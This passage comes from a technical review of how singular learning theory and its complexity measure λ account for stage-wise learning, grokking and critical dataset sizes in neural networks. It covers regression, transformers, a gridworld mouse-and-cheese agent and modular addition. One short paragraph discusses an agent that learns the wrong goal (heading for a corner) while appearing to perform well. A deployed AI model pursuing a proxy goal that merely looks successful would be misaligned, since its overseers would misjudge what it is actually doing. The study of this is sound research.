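Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations but reach no firm conclusion. The network may be too small to memorize so many tasks well enough to gain from it, and smaller networks did have a slightly lower threshold. Training may have been too short, but the network with 362 tasks did best on new tasks at step 28,300 and had more than 120,000 steps left to specialize. The late collapse of many weights may have made further learning difficult. The principle behind training may also differ from the Bayesian one at this point.

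Other researchers have explained similar detours without free energy. In a model by Nguyen and Reddy, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, the general solution appears first only because the network learns to use the context faster than it memorizes.

### Regret in place of loss

Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set and no correct answers, only rewards, so the free energy formula does not apply to it directly. Elliott and colleagues extended it by borrowing a principle from control theory, which treats the probability of an outcome as proportional to exp(−cost). The cost of an episode is the amount by which its reward falls short of the best expected reward from the same starting position. Averaged over episodes, this cost is the regret, G. The posterior then takes a familiar form:

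p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n G_n(w))

where G_n(w) is the regret of policy w estimated from n episodes. Elliott and colleagues prove that the total weight of a small region around a solution w₀ is, up to a factor that stays bounded,

exp(−n G_n(w₀)) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy formula, with regret in place of loss. Here λ comes from the volume of parameter settings whose regret is close to that of w₀.

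The theorem requires that no possible episode receive more reward than the best policy receives on average from the same start. This holds, for example, if every action has a predictable result and the network can represent an optimal policy. An episode's shortfall, meaning how far its reward falls below that average, is then never negative, so a policy with a tiny average shortfall must have a tiny shortfall in almost every episode it is likely to produce. That keeps the noise small near the optimum. In a game with an element of chance, a lucky episode can beat the best policy's average, and the proof no longer works.

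Regret also has no natural unit. If the designer doubles every reward, the task stays the same, but the regret doubles and the critical value of n/log n halves. A critical number of episodes therefore means little by itself.

### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern of falling regret and rising λ in a simple game. A mouse moves up, down, left or right on an 11 by 11 grid until it reaches a piece of cheese. Reaching it in T moves earns a reward of 0.98^(T−1) in the main experiment, so shorter paths earn more. In 40% of the episodes the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. A 15-layer convolutional network takes the whole grid as input and selects each move. The game has only 14,520 possible positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

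They chose these settings because the settings produced the largest share of runs with two clear transitions. The estimates of λ over 25 such runs were as follows.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Estimated λ (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 ± 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 ± 47 |
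| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

The regret stayed nearly level within each phase and dropped quickly between phases, while λ rose quickly at each drop. This pattern of opposing steps is the clearest in any of these experiments. The three policies also become visibly more complex. In phase 1 the mouse needs no information about the grid, in phase 2 it needs to know whether the cheese lies on its way, and in phase 3 it needs to know where the cheese is.

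A mouse in phase 2, the middle phase, often finds the cheese, but it is heading for the corner. If its designer stopped training then, the mouse would have the wrong goal but a fairly good record. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a simpler policy like this can keep the learner from finding a better one until it has enough data.

#### Skipped phases

Elliott and colleagues also varied the discount, which rewards speed, and the share of episodes with the cheese in the corner. They did 14 or 15 runs for each of 12 combinations. With a weaker discount (0.99 per move) and the cheese in the corner in 30% or 40% of episodes, every run went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. With a discount of 0.98 and the cheese in the corner in 30% of episodes, only some runs skipped phase 2.

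Under the free energy formula, learning can skip a phase, and whether it does so doesn't depend on the unit of reward. The step from phase 1 to phase 2 accounts for about a third of the total rise in λ from phase 1 to phase 3. With equal constants, phase 2 can therefore dominate the posterior only if it also removes more than a third of phase 1's regret. Based on the rewards of the three policies, it removes about 27% in the main experiment and about 25% with the weaker discount, which is too little in both cases.

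By this calculation the posterior would skip phase 2 in both cases, but the trained agents skipped it only in the second. This mismatch is not serious, because the estimates of λ vary so much. If the λ of phase 2 were 100 instead of 126, phase 2 would need to remove only 24% of the regret, and it would dominate for a while in both cases. The calculation does get the direction right, since the share of regret that phase 2 removes falls when the discount is weaker or the corner is less common, and the agents skipped the phase in those settings. But a simpler idea also explains this pattern, namely that training is more likely to miss a policy when there is less to gain from it.

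#### The last phase

In every run, λ declined slowly during phase 3. The policy and its regret hardly changed, so the network must have been finding simpler ways to represent the same behavior. This resembles the late decline in the regression networks, except that here performance hardly improved further. The drift that Larsson describes among equally good solutions could explain this fall, but not the earlier rises.

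### Do networks just learn simple things first?

Across these experiments, networks tend to reach simple, inaccurate solutions before complex, accurate ones. Researchers had described this tendency before anyone measured λ during training, and Chen and colleagues say one of these earlier studies shows the same pattern as their own main figure.

Singular learning theory adds a single measure of complexity. Earlier studies usually defined complexity to suit the problem, for example as the rank of a matrix. The estimator of λ works on polygons, language models and mice without any such choice, and in the language model it detected stages that the loss curve did not show. This is an advantage in measuring complexity, but complexity can rise in steps without a posterior, as it did in the linear networks.

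The estimates are also not comparable between experiments. Carroll and colleagues used a much weaker restraint than Hoogland and colleagues, so their estimates include directions with a curvature of only 0.0003, thousands of times flatter than those counted in the language model. The settings stay fixed within one experiment, so the ranking of solutions is more informative than the values.

An experiment to separate the Bayesian account from its rivals would have to change something that affects the predictions of only one of them, such as the size of the initial weights or the prior. If the order of the stages changed with the initial weights but not with anything that enters the free energy, that would be strong evidence against the Bayesian account. None of the four studies made that comparison.

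Only the polygon study both sampled the whole posterior and trained the same network. Sampling and training reached the same solutions, but their clearest transitions differed. For the transformers and the mouse, nobody has shown that the posterior goes through the transitions. Researchers measured λ near the trained parameters and inferred the posterior's transitions from the formula.

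## Delayed generalisation and critical dataset sizes

Some networks fit their training data early, fail on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly start getting them right. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. The usual example is modular addition, where the network must add two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and give the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 53, the answer to 50 + 10 is 7.

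There are 53² = 2,809 possible pairs. Researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest, so it can either memorize the training answers or learn a rule that covers every pair. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had grokked and found that it had learned such a rule. It turned each number into an angle and added the angles, as if on a clock face with p hours.

In grokking, the training loss is already close to zero when the long delay before generalisation begins, so a better fit can't be the main reason the network later generalises. If the rule it learns is simpler than a table of memorised answers, λ should fall, whereas each stage of the opposing staircases lowered the loss and raised λ.

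### No crossover at equal loss

For two solutions with equal loss, the free energy formula gives no crossover as n grows, unless the bounded terms are smaller for the one with the higher λ. The formula also doesn't strictly apply to the memorizing solution, because it concerns minima of the population loss and that solution is a minimum of the empirical loss only. A network that has memorized 1,124 of the 2,809 pairs gets most of the other 1,685 wrong, and small changes to its weights can usually reduce its average loss over all pairs. Its weights would also have to change to memorize one more training example, whereas a phase in the theory stays fixed as n grows.

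A Bayesian learner can still switch from memorizing to the rule, because each new example rules out most of the memorizing networks. This mechanism doesn't involve λ. We can treat the memorizing networks as a large family, with members for every way of filling in the answers. Each new example eliminates about 52 of every 53 members, which adds log 53, or about 4 units, to the family's free energy. The rule fits every example, so it is never eliminated. If the family's free energy starts 4,000 units below the rule's, the rule overtakes the family after about 1,000 examples. A similar process of elimination produced the sudden drop in error for the perceptron with binary weights.

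### Formulas for memorizing and generalizing

Cullen and colleagues calculated λ for quadratic networks, in which each of K hidden units squares a weighted sum of its inputs. For modular addition, a unit has 2p incoming weights (one for each possible value of each number) and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so one of the unit's 3p directions is free. If there is no other redundancy,

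λ = K(3p − 1)/2

They use this value for the generalizing solution. For the memorizing solution, they assume that the hidden units keep their random starting weights and only the outgoing weights are trained. That gives λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the sizes in their main experiment, λ is at most 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for generalizing. Their explanation of grokking requires the opposite order, and they don't discuss this. The order is reversed because one formula lets all the weights vary while the other freezes two-thirds of them, so the two values are not for solutions of the same model.

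Cullen and colleagues point out that a trained network may use fewer than K distinct units, which would lower its λ. For its λ to fall below 27,136, the generalizing solution could use at most 343 of the 1,024 units. But the estimated λ of their trained networks rose in proportion to K, even though networks of every width generalized. They conclude that the wider networks were not just small networks with redundant units added.

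At this width, the generalizing formula also exceeds a limit set by the task. The network has 53 outputs for each of 2,809 possible inputs, so at most 148,877 independent directions can change its predictions. Counting each direction as one half gives a λ of at most about 74,400. The formula's value is too high because it includes every coefficient of the network's quadratic function, while modular addition uses only some of them. Cullen and colleagues call their value a generic reference and accept that real networks may have a lower λ.

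### What the estimates did during grokking

The measurements support their account better than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starts on 40% of the pairs and estimated λ from the training data alone. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then declined while accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed sharply. They found similar curves with other values of p, widths and training settings.

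The sum of the curvatures of the loss, a simpler measure than λ, also peaked before the networks generalized and then fell. The two measures diverged only after accuracy stopped rising, when λ kept falling to a plateau but the sum of the curvatures rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was still simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that remained important.

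The absolute values of the estimates mean little, because estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude when only the sampler settings changed. The researchers therefore kept the settings fixed in the main experiments.

At higher learning rates, the delay was shorter and the peak in λ was lower. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate steers training away from regions with high λ, but they present this as an interpretation. A higher learning rate also moves the weights further at each step, which could shorten the delay by itself.

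Models with a lower λ may not always generalize better. In a side experiment on sine curves, Lakkapragada found that a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower estimated λ than a linear model that generalized. The two models had different architectures, so the result doesn't contradict a comparison within one network, but it is evidence against using λ alone to tell memorizing from generalizing.

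### Predicting the length of the delay

In December 2025, Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could predict how long grokking takes. The idea came from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to its activation energy. In Lakkapragada's version, the logarithm of the delay should be proportional to the difference in free energy between the memorizing network and the same network after it generalizes.

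Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on modular addition with p = 53, again using 40% of the pairs, and 168 of the networks grokked. Among those 168, log delay tended to fall as the free energy difference rose, but with wide scatter. Leaving out the other 332 may have distorted the relation, because some of them might have grokked with more training, and those would have had the longest delays.

Lakkapragada considers the downward slope consistent with the hypothesis, but the paper's formula predicts an upward slope if its effective inverse temperature is positive. The paper also defines the free energy difference as the earlier value minus the later one, which should be positive because the free energy is supposed to fall, but then describes it as negative. So it is hard to tell which result would have counted against the hypothesis.

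A repeat on 60 toy models of superposition was inconclusive. Lakkapragada smoothed each loss curve, marked a transition wherever the loss fell by at least 10% of its total decline, and compared consecutive transitions. This time the line sloped upward, but it sloped downward with a cruder way of detecting transitions.

Even a cleaner experiment would face a difficulty with the law itself. The energy in the Arrhenius law is the height of the barrier that a reaction has to cross. The difference in energy between the start and end of the reaction does not determine that height. Paper releases a great deal of energy when it burns, but a book can sit in a library for centuries without burning because paper has to get hot before it catches fire.

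Suppose the final state's free energy is 10 units lower than the starting state's. A barrier 5 units above the starting state lengthens the wait by a factor of about 150, and a barrier 15 units above it lengthens the wait by a factor of about 3.3 million. The 10-unit difference determines only the ratio of forward to backward crossing rates, which is about 22,000 in both cases.

Estimates of λ before and after grokking describe only the two ends of the path, not the barrier between them. They could still correlate with the delay if larger drops in free energy happened to go with lower barriers. Lakkapragada does not give a method for estimating the barrier and leaves this to future work.

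A long delay can occur without a barrier. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) solved a small model whose input has one useful feature and d features of pure noise. The useful feature always determines the correct label, +1 or −1, but its size is only ε. The network multiplies the useful feature by a product of two weights, uv, and each noise feature by its own weight.

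The noise weights adjust quickly and can fit most of the training labels by chance. The useful feature's contribution, εuv, starts small and grows along the same S-shaped curve as the connection in the two-weight linear network. When there are more examples than noise features, training moves steadily away from a saddle toward the useful solution, with no barrier in between. How long this takes depends on the starting weights, ε, and how much of the labels the noise features can't explain.

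That unexplained share is about 1 − d/n. With d = 360 noise features, it is 10% at n = 400 and 50% at n = 720, so the useful contribution grows about five times as fast with the larger sample. When n is smaller than d, the noise features can fit every label, so nothing is left for the useful feature to explain and the network does not generalize. The critical dataset size in this model is therefore n = d, which follows from counting noise features and does not involve λ.

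In experiments with 400 examples and 360 or 395 noise features, Gning and Dohmatob observed delays that agreed with their predictions. They also found that weight decay is not necessary for grokking, and that too much of it keeps the network from reaching the target accuracy.

### Choosing between equally accurate rules

*Patterning* tests more directly whether λ influences what a network learns. It changes the training data to alter the λ of one solution relative to another, then trains new networks, instead of following λ after the fact.

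The task was to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is incorrectly nested, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only checks whether the two counts are equal. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

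For trained networks of both kinds, the researchers estimated how λ would change if a given training example had slightly more weight. Sequences that were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised λ for the nesting rule, so adding more of them should favor counting. Sequences with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but too many closing brackets through most of their length, seemed to raise λ for the counting rule, so adding more of them should favor nesting.

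| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences (100 networks) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and in the first, all 100 networks learned to count. The new examples had the same label under both rules, so they provided no evidence about which rule was right.

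The second change was meant to raise λ for the counting rule, but when the researchers measured λ on the "almost equal" data, it had fallen for both rules, and much further for nesting. The difference in λ still shifted in favor of nesting, so the result fits the theory, but the shift did not happen in the way the method for choosing examples had predicted. The researchers suggest that the method may not be accurate for changes of this size, because it assumes very small changes to the data.

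This is some of the better evidence that λ matters under SGD, because the prediction came before the training, but it doesn't show that the networks behave like samples from a posterior. If two equally accurate solutions differ in λ by only 1, the formula gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the lower λ at n = 1,000. The original data produced a mixture of both rules, which under a posterior would require nearly equal values of λ or bounded terms that happened to compensate. The added sequences may also have changed how quickly SGD learned each rule, and the experiment can't separate that effect from a preference for low λ.

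### Thresholds in the amount and variety of data

Other researchers have looked for critical amounts of data without using λ. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of training examples in modular addition. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of different tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) modeled the effects of the number of tasks and the length of training.

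| Study | What increases | What the network moves toward | How sharp the change is | Measure of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Training examples | The general rule | Sharp in test accuracy | Size of the weights needed for a given output |
| Raventós and colleagues | Tasks | The general solution | Smooth, and steeper with more data per task | None |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Training steps, at a fixed number of tasks | The memorized tasks | S-shaped, fastest near the crossover | Compressed size of a program and its data |

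#### Fewer examples and a return to memorizing

Varma and colleagues explain grokking in terms of efficiency. Weight decay favors efficient solutions, which produce confident outputs with small weights. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network has more answers to store, while the efficiency of a general rule stays the same. At some critical dataset size the two should be equally efficient.

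They separately checked how large the weights had to be for memorizing and for using the rule, in one-layer transformers with p = 113. Networks trained on random labels could only memorize, and they needed larger weights to produce a given output as the number of examples grew. For networks that used the rule, the size of the weights did not depend on the size of the dataset.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that grokking should be reversible. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they learned the rule, then continued training them on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The change was sharp and happened at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of the weight decay, as they had predicted.

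Near the critical size, some networks should end up with a mixture of the two solutions. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six finished with intermediate test accuracy, 83% in one case. Test accuracy changes steeply with the proportions of the mixture, so part of the transition's sharpness comes from using accuracy as the measure. The proportions themselves may change more gradually.

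The experiment resembles a Bayesian transition in n, but a different term of the free energy drives it. Under a Gaussian prior, the squared size of the weights is part of the constant term, which the formula assumes does not grow with n. Here the squared size does grow for the memorizing solution, because that solution changes with every added example. If λ log n also had a large effect, stronger weight decay would change the balance between the two terms and should usually move the threshold. The threshold did not move, which suggests that weight size was the main influence.

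Unlike a posterior, the solution a network reaches also depends on its training history. The time to grok rises extremely fast as the dataset shrinks, and Varma and colleagues put the critical size well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had shown ordinary grokking. A network that starts from random weights may therefore still be memorising at a dataset size where one that had already learned the rule would retain it.

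Varma and colleagues acknowledge that networks can grok without weight decay, which their explanation doesn't cover. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a bias similar to that of weight decay.

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, explains the boundary differently. The training data determine whether the optimization landscape contains memorizing solutions, generalizing ones or both. When both exist, a low learning rate tends to keep the network near the generalizing solution, while a high one tends to take it to a memorizing solution that scores better on the quantity being optimized. The outcome near this boundary thus depends on the learning rate, which does not appear in the free energy formula.

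#### More tasks

Raventós and colleagues studied the in-context regression problem for which Carroll and colleagues later estimated λ. The networks memorized the tasks when there were few and used ridge regression when there were many. To find the boundary, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. For up to about 16,000 tasks, the extra data moved the networks closer to the memorizing solution. At about 33,000 tasks and above, it moved them closer to ridge regression. For a smaller network, the threshold was between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks.

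Behavior changed smoothly as M increased, but the change became steeper with more sequences per task. Raventós and colleagues infer that it would be perfectly sharp in the limit of infinitely many sequences. This limit differs from the one in singular learning theory, where more data at a fixed M should always lead to the more accurate solution. Above the threshold, their networks instead moved toward the solution with the higher training loss.

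Raventós and colleagues considered whether these networks simply needed more training. Below the threshold, the small networks came closest to ridge regression at a training step that grew roughly as the square root of M, and then moved away from it. Above the threshold, they never moved away, even in runs of 2 million steps. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the learning dynamics differ above and below the threshold, though no finite run can rule out that the networks would move away later.

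Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold number of tasks but did not affect the threshold for ungrokking. This difference makes sense if weight decay trades off against the training loss. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so only their efficiency matters. Memorizing fits better in the regression task, but a stronger weight penalty can outweigh that advantage.

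#### A trade-off without λ

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the competition between these two solutions into a formula that gives numerical predictions. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictions. After N training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

a N^(1−s) ΔL − ΔC

Here ΔL is how much memorizing lowers the loss and ΔC is how much complexity it adds. They estimated each predictor's complexity by writing a program for it and measuring the size of the program and its data after compression with standard software. The memorizing program has to include the list of tasks, so it grows with M. They chose a, s and an exponent on the complexity values to fit the outputs of trained networks.

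The log odds are zero at

N = (ΔC / (a ΔL))^(1/(1−s))

This resembles the critical sample size in singular learning theory, where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, however, the complexity penalty stays fixed during training, and the evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. If s were 0.5, for example, a million steps would count as a thousand. A tenfold increase in the ratio of complexity to loss would then delay the switch by a factor of 100, compared with about 14 in the earlier two-unit example.

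Slower accumulation of evidence could also explain why networks stay with the general solution for so much longer than a posterior would. But Wurgaft and colleagues assume this slowdown rather than derive it from Bayes' rule. They base the assumption on how loss usually falls during training, and then fit the slowdown's strength.

The formula fits very well for regression, classification, and a simpler task in which the network estimates the mixture of balls in an urn. It also worked for combinations of M and N not used to fit it. The average R² over the regression experiments was 0.97. The formula correctly predicted that the time before networks switch to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last two observed switches departed from the predicted curve.

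Wider networks memorized more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty. The penalty is a useful description, but it depends on the network as well as the program, so it can't be determined from the program's compressed size alone.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about networks trained on many tasks. They argue that even these networks drift slowly toward memorizing, but the switch comes so late that it seems it will never happen. They show such a drift in the urn task, which doesn't directly refute the regression result. Their formula also allows the waiting time to approach infinity as the two predictors become more alike.

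None of these three studies measured λ. Carroll and colleagues did, but made only qualitative predictions. Predicting a threshold from λ would mean estimating it for both solutions at several dataset sizes or numbers of tasks, calculating where one solution should replace the other, and only then training the networks to test the prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues see the lack of an architecture-dependent measure as a crucial limitation of their work, and suggest building on recent research that counts the effective parameters a network uses for each solution.
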